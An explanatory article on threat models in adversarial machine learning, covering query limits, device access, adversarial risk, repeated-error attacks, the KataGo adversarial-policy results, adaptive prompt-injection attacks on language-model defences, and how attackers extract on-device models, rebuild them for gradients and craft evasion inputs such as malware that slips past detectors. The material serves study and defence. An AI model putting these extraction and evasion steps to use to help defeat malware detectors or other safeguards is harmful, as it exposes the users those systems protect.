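# Threat models for adversarial robustness: device access, unlimited queries, and systems without an adversary

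## What a threat model is and which attackers are compared

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Spammers and malware authors were crafting inputs to get past filters long before the subject had a name. Many researchers took it up after 2013, when a group led by Christian Szegedy showed that a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it.

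Whether a system counts as robust depends on the attacker considered. Someone who has copied the model onto their own computer can do things that a stranger with three attempts at a web form cannot. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defence is claimed to work. The attacker, or adversary, is anyone who chooses inputs to make the system fail. Researchers usually assume a very strong attacker, who either has a copy of the model or can query it without limit. Defending against that attacker takes a lot of resources, so defenders need to know when they have to assume one that strong and when they can assume a weaker one.

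### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image or a program file, and returns a score for each possible label. The system's answer is the label with the highest score, and $y$ is the correct label. Its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what $f$ computes. Training uses the loss $L(f(x), y)$ to measure error, and the loss is large when a wrong label has the highest score.

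The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses these slopes to improve the model. We can also compute the gradient with respect to the input while holding the weights fixed. If the slope for one feature of a file is 0.3, raising that feature by a small amount $h$ raises the loss by about $0.3h$. Anyone who knows the architecture and the weights can compute these slopes exactly, and so can tell which changes to an input make a mistake more likely.

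An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it emphasizes that an adversary supplied the input, whatever the input looks like. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input $x$ and may change it only a little. The altered input $x'$ must satisfy $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit.

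For images, $D$ is usually a norm, which measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, set $\epsilon$ to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and to 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, following a public ranking of defences. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps.

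With a limit in place, robustness becomes a quantity. One definition, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, is the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Researchers measure adversarial robustness by averaging a model's loss over the test inputs, with each input altered in the most damaging way the limit allows. They usually can't find the worst alteration exactly, so they run the best attack they have instead. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

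Gilmer and colleagues argue that the $\epsilon$ rule matches real attackers rather poorly. Sliding an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under any of these norms. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable alteration and could not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the audience doesn't mind. A malware author has even more freedom, since any program will do as long as it still runs and does its damage.

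Carlini and colleagues concede that the $\epsilon$ rule is highly limited, but they defend it because it is precise enough to measure and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. However, a model that passes the $\epsilon$ test may still fail against an attacker who ignores $\epsilon$, and most people who attack malware detectors have good reason to ignore it.

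### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any error and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In malware detection, the attacker usually wants only one error, a malicious file classified as harmless. The taxonomy of attacker goals from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes making a system unavailable and extracting private information from it. Adversarial examples fall under its category of integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system give wrong outputs.

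A threat model limits the attacker's capabilities, for example by capping the size of the perturbation or requiring that modified malware still work. It has to exclude some capabilities altogether, because an attacker who can flip bits in the stored weights or tamper with the software that feeds data to the model will defeat any defence of the kind discussed here. Preventing those attacks is a matter for ordinary computer security. The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the architecture, the weights, the training data and the defence itself.

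Nobody can test a defence without a stated threat model. Suppose a company announces that its image classifier resists adversarial examples, but states no threat model. A critic could refute the claim by painting over the whole image, or the company could dismiss every successful attack as one it never had in mind, so that no experiment would count against the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict it, and that this holds even for researchers with no interest in security.

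*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends making specific, testable claims about robustness. For example, a claim might state that a classifier keeps 90% accuracy when the attacker knows its architecture and weights and can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can test this claim by altering images within that limit and counting the errors, and it is false if accuracy falls to 60%.

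Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They broke six completely and one partly. The results counted as refutations because the attacks stayed within the limits each paper had set. If a paper had claimed robustness to changes below a certain size under one norm, an attack using a different norm might have been informative, but it would not have disproved the claim.

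The attacks in that study were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Off-the-shelf attacks were tuned against older defences, and may fail against a new one because of problems that an informed attacker could quickly fix.

### Why secrecy of the design earns little credit

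The assumption of an informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained everything but the key. Many people handle a widely used design, so somebody will capture, buy or leak it. Replacing the design everywhere is slow, whereas changing a key takes almost no effort. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers.

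For machine learning, Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

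A model's weights are a poor secret of this kind. Replacing them requires retraining the model, and NIST lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to learn about a model's internals, as an established class of attack. Hiding the weights can still help a defender, but a leak is expensive and hard to undo.

Following the principle, Athalye and colleagues argue that any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, as well as query access. A query consists of submitting one input to the model and receiving whatever output it returns. This minimum does not include the weights, the training data, or the values of any random numbers drawn at run time, so a defender may still assume that these stay hidden.

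There is evidence, however, that a defender can gain by concealing whether a model has defences. Fenaux and colleagues studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model (one they have trained or obtained to stand in for the target) and then uses it on the target. They ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. Some of the classifiers had defences, including robust training, which lowers errors on adversarial examples but usually takes more compute and reduces ordinary accuracy. Attackers did more damage when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended.

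However, concealment helped most when the target model had no other protection. Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, undefended surrogates cut accuracy by about 49 percentage points more on average than the best-performing defended surrogate. Against defended targets, a defended surrogate cut accuracy by as little as 4.6 points more than undefended ones. The benefit also depends on the attacker having only one attempt, because an attacker who can submit two inputs can try one surrogate of each kind.

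### Two questions inside "white-box" and "black-box"

White-box access means the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. Black-box access means the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internals. Both terms are common but imprecise. Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that authors were using white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box to mean slightly different things, and chose to list what the attacker knows instead of defining the terms again.

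The term "black-box" covers both an attacker with ten queries and an attacker with ten million. An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can make before cost, time, detection or a hard limit stops them. In practice, "unlimited queries" means a budget so large that it does not constrain the attack. The query budget is separate from whether the attacker can read the weights, and NIST's taxonomy lists query access under capabilities and white-box access under knowledge. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a systematization of research on what attackers know, likewise separates fixed information, such as weights, from information the attacker gets by querying, and includes a running count of remaining queries with the latter.

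*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, in which attackers train an imitation of a commercial model on its answers. It describes an attacker by the number of queries allowed, the number of distinct prompts allowed and a profile of the interface, and it does not count computation on the attacker's own machines. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A limit on queries can be a real defence, unlike a limit on the attacker's computing, because the defender runs the server and can refuse to answer.

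What the model returns also affects how much an attacker learns. A label alone reveals less than a full set of scores, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes interfaces that return input gradients but hide the weights. Calling an attacker with this access black-box understates what they can see, while calling them white-box wrongly implies that they have the weights. Still, most cases can be sorted by whether the attacker can read the weights and whether their queries are limited.

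| | No effective limit on queries | A limit on queries binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker can read the weights** | An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify; a detector whose file the attacker has unpacked | Stolen weights of an online service that adds further checks on its own servers |
| **Attacker cannot read the weights** | A locked detector that will scan any file on the attacker's own computer | A metered online scanner; face unlock on a stolen phone |

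Few attackers fall in the top right cell, because anyone who has the weights can run a private copy as often as they like. A query limit then protects only the parts of the live service that the attacker does not have. In the bottom left cell, the attacker cannot compute gradients directly but can try inputs without limit.

That case shows why device access needs its own name. Device access means possession of a device or file that contains a working copy of the model, whether or not its weights can be read. It usually removes the query limit, because nobody else can count the attacker's queries. The stolen phone is an exception. Apple allows five unsuccessful Face ID matches before the phone requires a passcode, so a thief may have the whole recognition system and still get only five tries.

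### One detector, three deployments

A malware detector, a classifier that labels program files "malicious" or "harmless", illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a vendor trains one model and uses it in three ways.

In the shipped deployment, the model runs on customers' computers. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *FDM*, a framework for building malware detectors. A scanner on the customer's machine compares each incoming file with known signatures. If none matches, a local machine-learning model scores the file. If the score exceeds a threshold, the file goes to the vendor's cloud for closer analysis. The vendor later pushes new signatures and an updated model to every machine. A malware author can get device access by becoming a customer, then disconnect the machine from the network and test variants of a file without sending the vendor any samples.

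The metered deployment keeps the model on the vendor's server and answers requests up to a quota. For example, the file-scanning service VirusTotal limits its free interface to 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, according to its *Public vs Premium API*. At the maximum rate, an attacker would reach the daily limit in a little over two hours, and one account could make about 182,000 requests a year. Paying customers have limits set by their licences. The terms forbid registering several accounts to get round the quota, though a malware author may ignore this rule.

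In the internal deployment, the vendor runs the model only on files that no outsider supplies, such as its own programs before release, and no one chooses those files to cause an error. The model can still fail on them, for instance after a new compiler changes how every program looks. Such a change is an example of natural distribution shift, a difference between training and deployment inputs that nobody produced to cause errors.

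This deployment is internal because of where its files come from, regardless of where the server is. The cloud analysis that Vhito and colleagues describe also runs on the vendor's premises, but it processes samples from customers' machines, and malware authors wrote some of those samples. The vendor's own programs also stop being a safe case once the build includes a code library that a stranger can edit.

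## What changes when someone is trying to cause errors

The vendor's internal detector runs on whatever files arrive. In the shipped and metered deployments, some files come from people trying to cause errors. A model that rarely fails on ordinary files can fail on almost all of these, even with the same weights.

### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Let $f(x)$ now stand for the label that the system gives to input $x$. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs the designers expect, each with its correct label $y$. Ordinary risk is

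$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

Ordinary risk is the probability that the system gets an input wrong when the input arrives in the usual way. A test set gives a direct estimate of it. If a detector mislabels 20 of 10,000 test files, its ordinary risk is about 0.2%.

Adversarial risk adds an attacker who may replace $x$ with any input in an allowed set $A(x)$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\text{some } x' \in A(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\right]$$

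The original input $x$ is still drawn at random, but it now counts as an error if the model mislabels any input in the allowed set $A(x)$. The set should contain only inputs for which $y$ is still the right answer, or the measure would penalise a model for being correct. If $A(x)$ contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, this is the worst-case loss of the previous section, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) treats ordinary risk as the special case in which the allowed set contains only the original input. Adding inputs to the set can raise adversarial risk but can't lower it.

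A stricter measure is worst-case risk, the largest loss on any input that could occur. Nobody can search the whole input space, so *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) treats adversarial risk as a workable substitute. Adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk, and measuring it with a weak attack gives an even lower figure. One defence for CIFAR-10 kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but Uesato and colleagues brought it below 10% with a stronger attack.

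Unlike ordinary circumstances, an adversary can choose inputs, search for ones that cause errors, repeat a failure once found, and adapt after the defender acts. The formula for adversarial risk covers choice and search. It also assumes adaptation, because the attacker picks $x'$ after $f$ is fixed. It leaves out repetition, because each $x$ is a fresh random draw. For this reason, Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls the usual measure "not truly worst case".

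### Finding one mistake and reusing it

Suppose the detector mislabels 1 in 10,000 malicious files. In ordinary use, it makes about 100 errors per million malicious files. The errors fall on unrelated files and customers, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Now suppose a malware author can test files before releasing any. If each test is independent, the probability that at least one of 30,000 files gets through is

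$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

The average search takes 10,000 tests, and half of all searches succeed within about 7,000. The author then sends the successful file to a million machines. Because the detector is deterministic, it gives the same answer on every machine and fails a million times instead of 100, although its ordinary risk hasn't changed.

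The time an attacker needs to run 30,000 tests depends on access. On the attacker's own computer, at ten files a second, they take 50 minutes. Under a quota of 500 a day, like the one on VirusTotal's free interface, they take 60 days.

The calculation assumes independent tests, but thirty thousand slightly edited copies of one program are not independent, and a detector that recognises the original for a good reason may catch them all. On the other hand, the 95% figure assumes an attacker who guesses blindly, and a competent one would do better by using each answer to choose the next input.

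Goodfellow describes this kind of reuse as a correlated attack. Machine learning usually assumes that test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the training data. Most research on adversarial examples drops the second assumption, because the attacker alters the inputs, but still treats them as independent. An attacker who repeats a known mistake drops the first as well. If the attacker makes $m$ submissions to a classifier with ordinary error rate $r$, and repeats the first mistake they find, Goodfellow gives the resulting error rate as

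$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a classifier has error rate $r$, an attacker needs $1/r$ submissions on average to find a mistake. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% error makes its first mistake after about 50 images. An attacker with 10,000 submissions can then resubmit that image every time, which makes the error rate over the whole run about 99.5%. For any $r$ above zero, this rate approaches 100% as the deployment gets longer.

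Goodfellow estimates that keeping the error rate under this attack to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. That seems too lenient, because the formula uses the average search time and some attackers find an error sooner. Averaging over all possible search times gives an error rate under attack of about 37% when the ordinary rate is 1 in 10,000, and getting it down to 5% requires an ordinary rate of about 1 in 100,000. The correction strengthens his conclusion that no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure on many tasks.

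Several obvious remedies have limited effect. Robust training usually leaves ordinary error unchanged or raises it, so it doesn't help against an attacker who starts from ordinary mistakes. If the model randomizes its answers with fixed probabilities, the attacker has to count how often each input fails. But if a wrong label is more likely than the right one on even one input, the attacker can repeat that input and succeed more than half the time. Letting the model refuse to answer lowers $r$, but not to zero.

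Goodfellow also considers a model that remembers every input and abstains on repeats. This keeps the error rate at or below $r$ against exact repetition, but the model would also abstain when two people receive the same legitimate email, and an attacker can get around it by adding a little noise to each copy. An attacker with their own copy of the model can do better by privately collecting thousands of different mistakes and using each one once. Goodfellow offers the idea only as proof that a changing model can do something a fixed one can't, since he thinks any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once the attacker finds a weak point. He says he has no complete solution.

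Repeated attempts help an attacker more when failure has few consequences. In one of Goodfellow's cases, a camera at a guarded building checks faces against a list of people allowed in, and an intruder wears patterned glasses designed to fool it. An intruder who has to test the glasses at the door risks arrest each time, so a low error rate is a deterrent. If the intruder can buy the same recognition system and test at home, a low error rate only reduces the number of people who can find a pair that works for them. In his other case, a detector of faked images is 99% accurate, but a propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. Nearly any damaging image will do, and passing the detector makes it more convincing.

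The attack gets harder when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides $r$ by the number of possible labels, so with ten labels, blind search takes about ten times as long. In speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence, blind search for a chosen sentence is hopeless. A malware detector has only two labels, so the added difficulty gives its vendor little protection.

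The Go program KataGo plays far better on average than any person, but that did not protect it from attackers who could search for a mistake and repeat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could submit any board position to a fixed copy of its network but couldn't read the weights. Using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo, they trained an opponent that won over 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by creating positions in which KataGo lets it capture a large ring of stones. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer.

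### Which inputs the attacker may use

Adversarial risk depends heavily on the allowed set $A(x)$, which should match what real attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into five kinds.

| Allowed input | Who picks the starting point | Limit on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | No person can detect the change | No compelling real case found |
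| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | The original content survives | An intimate photo posted to harass someone, who must stay recognisable |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person would take it for a real input | A television advert whose sound makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries the attacker's payload | Spam; malware that still works |
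| Unconstrained input | The attacker | None | Anything held up to the face unlock of a stolen phone |

Most defences target the top row, where an attacker receives a random input and makes a tiny change. In the bottom three rows, the attacker doesn't need the random input. The allowed set then barely depends on $x$, so adversarial risk becomes worst-case risk. If an attacker will accept any working malware, one undetected program raises the adversarial risk on malicious files to 100%.

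Gilmer and colleagues propose checking whether a set of rules makes sense by asking whether the attacker could win without doing anything clever. In their "test set attack", the adversary changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. All the defences they surveyed were vulnerable to it, since all had some test error. Many had more test error than an undefended model, so by this measure the defence had made the model more vulnerable. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog, carried out something close to this attack for fun, fooling the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

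Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker uses a wider set of changes than the defence was built for. The best defence on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew a line across the digit at a random angle, leaving the digit readable, and tried again if the model still classified it correctly. The attack needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error and used no knowledge of the model's weights, architecture or training data. In a separate test, they changed only the background, away from the digit's strokes, and accuracy fell to zero.

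The defence's designers claimed robustness only to small changes, so neither result refutes it. MNIST is also a toy problem, and lines might be less effective against a model trained to expect them. But the experiment undermines the hope that robustness to small changes would carry over to larger ones, because even a very simple attack succeeded. A defender filtering uploaded images has to expect people to draw on them.

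*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would give attackers the widest sensible set of inputs. Models would label images as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image that human judges agreed was clearly one or the other. One confident mistake would break a defence, and the main prize would go to the first defence to last 90 days. Models would first have to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary images, so they could not win by abstaining on everything. These rules measure something very close to worst-case risk. They suit systems where a single failure is a disaster or where an attacker can reuse it freely, but they are too harsh for a system whose errors do little harm and are hard to repeat.

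### Who moves last

An attacker who must commit to a procedure before the defender responds is much easier to defend against. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces inputs from some fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples, label them correctly and train on them like any other data. If the procedure depends on the model's weights or outputs, retraining changes the attack too, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

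Game theory has a general statement of this advantage. Let $R(f,a)$ be the error rate of model $f$ under attack $a$. Then

$$\max_a \min_f R(f,a) \;\le\; \min_f \max_a R(f,a)$$

On the left, the attacker commits to $a$ and the defender picks the best model against it. On the right, the defender commits to $f$ and the attacker picks the best attack. The defender's error rate is at least as high when moving first as when moving second, and often much higher.

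In the Go research, attackers and defenders each had a turn to respond to the other. The first attack that Wang and colleagues found tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on points. They added a rule that prevented this, and the attack stopped working. They then searched again, this time against the patched program, and found the ring-capturing opponent. KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training.

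In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the retrained KataGo never lost to the original ring-capturing opponent. They then trained that opponent further against the retrained version, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and it won with a slight variant of the same strategy.

Tseng and colleagues also simulated the arms race in advance, over nine rounds. In each round, a defender trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against that defender. With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat every attacker it had already faced. The new attacker then usually beat that defender, especially when the defender searched little. After the ninth round, a fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation won 81% of games. The defence had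 some value, since the final defender was harder to beat when it searched more deeply. Still, Go should be a favourable case for a defender, because it has a small set of legal moves and the weakness is known and can be explained to beginners.

Similar results appear for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports breaking 12 published defences by adapting the attacks to each one. Success rates were above 90% for most of them, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could see the results and revise the attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that attackers can keep learning about a fixed defence,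 which does not improve in response to their attacks.

It would be natural to conclude that defenders should keep moving too, and spam filters do get regular updates. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated repair is enough. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, testing finds each unrepaired one with probability at least $\epsilon$ per round (here $\epsilon$ is a chance of discovery, not a perturbation limit), every repair works, and no later update undoes it. The probability that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is then at most

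$$N(1-\epsilon)^t$$

If there are 1,000 attacks and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding each one, about 990 rounds are enough to find them all with 95% probability. The guarantee is weaker if the set of attacks keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer inputs. Testers eventually find and repair each particular attack, but there may always be at least one still open, which is enough for a persistent attacker.

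Repairing a system one attack at a time works only if the repairs are few enough to complete and the defender sees each attack, and both conditions are hard to meet. In Go, training against one form of the ring attack left close variants open, so the system needed far more separate repairs than a person looking at the board would guess. A malware author can test a file privately on a shipped detector, so the vendor can't learn from the attack until the malware is released. The author can then use the file until the detector's next update.

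### How many errors there are, and how easy they are to find

If any mistake can be fatal, it seems sensible to make fewer of them, as Gilmer and colleagues broadly advise. They argue that a classifier that is wrong over a larger volume of the inputs available to the attacker should only be easier to attack, and that defenders should treat any rise in test error as a loss of security unless they can justify it.

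Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in a subsection of his own. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. Without an attacker, the important measure is how often ordinary use runs into an error, but under attack it matters more whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and highly repeatable.

His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that uses the gradient to move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction expected to raise the loss. It produces exactly one altered image for any starting image, and that single point takes up no volume in the input space. Yet for most undefended models that image is very likely to cause an error. A defender could therefore remove a vast number of errors elsewhere without affecting this attacker. He adds that the right balance between ordinary and adversarial accuracy depends on how often an attacker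 is present.

There is evidence on both sides. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's error rate was below 1 in 100 million. Random guessing would take over 100 million attempts on average to find one, so the rarity of errors gave little protection against a skilled search, which supports Goodfellow's view. But the networks in the same experiment were already almost as robust to small changes as their error rates allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce the errors, as his co-authors argued. Nobody had shown that this second finding holds for real images.

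The disagreement depends largely on how the attacker searches. Suppose the vendor retrains its detector and cuts the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A blind search now takes 100,000 attempts on average instead of 10,000. At 500 queries a day, that is 200 days instead of 20, which may be enough to make the attacker give up. An attacker who can test ten files a second on a private copy needs less than three hours. An attacker who can compute gradients isn't searching blindly, so the lower error rate may not slow them down at all.

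## How access to the device becomes an attack

A detector installed on a customer's computer contains everything needed to compute gradients, but an attacker first has to recover the model from the product and rebuild it in a form that can compute them. They can then design an adversarial example in private and use it against everyone else's copy. Any of these steps can fail, and the protections a vendor can use differ mainly in which step they make harder.

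### Recovering the model

An Android app is an archive file that anyone can unpack. Many apps run their models with TensorFlow Lite, a Google framework for phones that stores a model's architecture and weights in one file, usually with a name ending in ".tflite". *Smart App Attack* (2022) decompiles the app, looks for files with names like that, and runs each model on random data to check that it works. Security researchers call this static analysis because the app itself never has to run.

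Encrypting the file defeats such a search, but the phone has to decrypt the model before using it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains how an attacker with full control of their own phone can intercept the function that loads the model and copy the decrypted version. Most of the software that runs models on phones is open source, so the function is fairly easy to find. The same method works on a model that the app downloads each time and never saves. Static analysis was enough to recover the model from SafetyCore itself, a Google service that checks images on Android phones.

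Estimates of how often extraction works vary. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that an attacker could still extract models from 66% of the rest. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers, describes a larger analysis from 2024 that covered more than 200,000 Android apps. Extracting models from the app packages succeeded about 49% of the time. More advanced methods, such as reading the phone's memory or inferring the model from indirect signals, worked on test systems but often failed on real apps.

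Models built into an operating system take more work to reach. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that Apple devices ship with hundreds of them, stored in an undocumented format across dozens of private folders. Extracting them in bulk requires either Apple's firmware images or a jailbroken device (one with Apple's restrictions removed), and the researchers used both.

### Rebuilding it so that gradients work

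A model recovered from a phone usually can't compute gradients. TensorFlow Lite leaves out the code for them because an app only needs the model's outputs. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes how to restore this ability. The attacker reads the architecture and weights from the file, rebuilds the network in an ordinary training framework, and copies in the weights. They then run the same inputs through both versions to check that the outputs match.

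*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) introduced REOM, a tool that automates the process. REOM converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models into versions that support gradients. Some developers compile a model into machine code, which leaves no model file to find, but this also appears to be reversible. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that uses machine learning to turn compiled programs back into models, with 99% accuracy on 18 common networks. However, common networks are an easier test than a vendor's own design.

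An attacker who can't read a model's weights can sometimes use a more readable copy of the model instead. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that models in Apple's Core ML format revealed their structure but not their weights. The researchers looked for a counterpart of the same model in a more readable format, built adversarial examples on it, and used them against the Core ML version. Protecting a model in an iPhone app therefore does little good if the company ships the same model unprotected on Android.

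### Optimising the input

With gradients available, the attacker can improve an input in small steps. The standard method for bounded changes is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, and the starting point $x_0$ is the original input $x$ or a random point close to it. As in the first section, $f$ returns a score for each label, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. $\nabla_{x_t}$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1, −1 or 0, so every value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size. The projection $\Pi_{A(x)}$ then moves the result to the nearest input in the allowed set $A(x)$.

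Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit $\epsilon$ is 8 and the step size $\alpha$ is 2. If the slope stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. If the slope turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel's value starts to fall. The fast gradient sign method from the previous section is a single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$, starting from the original input.

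Despite the word "descent" in its name, this version of PGD increases the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. PGD may get stuck on an alteration that is bad for the model but not the worst possible, so attackers usually run it from several random starting points. Ten runs of a hundred steps require a thousand gradient calculations, all on the attacker's own machine.

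### Getting it to someone else's copy

The attacker now has an input that fools their own copy of the product. If every copy is identical and processes the input in the same way, the input will fool the others too, but only if the attacker can deliver it to them.

*Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) sorts attackers on phones by what they control. An input-level attacker controls only the data that goes into the model. A model-level attacker can copy or alter the stored model file. An execution-level attacker can watch or interfere with the program while it runs, for instance by reading memory just after the model has been decrypted.

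They consider model-level access the more practical assumption because anyone can install the app on their own phone. Execution-level access is practical for the same reason, although attacking the software running on a stranger's phone is much harder. Input-level access is a more demanding assumption because a phone's owner normally decides what goes into it.

An evasion attack requires model-level or execution-level access, which is easy to get on the attacker's own device, and then input-level access to the victim's copy. The difficulty of getting input-level access depends on the application. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer. The patient takes the photograph, so a stranger with a perfect copy of the model still has no obvious way to alter the photograph. A malware detector scans files written by strangers, so an attacker already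 has input-level access.

Cameras fall between these cases. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes digital attacks, in which the attacker can set every bit of the input, from physical attacks, in which the attacker can change only the scene in front of the camera. The researchers ran digital attacks across their sample of apps, but physical attacks on only three representative models.

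### What the app studies measured

Four of the experiments reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues show roughly how well such attacks work on real phone models. They date from 2022 to 2024 and measure different things.

TIM, a testing tool from 2024, rebuilds an app's model in a form that supports gradients, along with the code that prepares the model's inputs, and then attacks the model. The review reports that 47% of the commercial apps tested were potentially vulnerable. It gives the sample size as 1,250 apps, but in the same discussion it gives 1,250 as the number of apps on which a different tool, DeMistify, succeeded. One of these figures may be a copying error, so the percentage is safer to use than the sample size.

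Cao and colleagues, also in 2024, did not open the model file. They modified each app to record the model's inputs and outputs, trained a surrogate on these pairs, and used it for a transfer attack. The attack succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten real apps. Ten apps is a small sample, but the result matters to any vendor relying on encryption, because the attack works without decrypting the weights.

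*Smart App Attack* exploits the fact that most app developers fine-tune a public image model, training it a little further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. The attacker extracts the app's model, identifies the public model it came from, and uses that public model to build a small classifier that separates one target class from everything else. Adversarial examples for that classifier often fool the app as well. The review's figure of "over 70%" for this attack is the share of apps on which it worked, which Huang and colleagues report as 38 of 53 apps with fine-tuned models.

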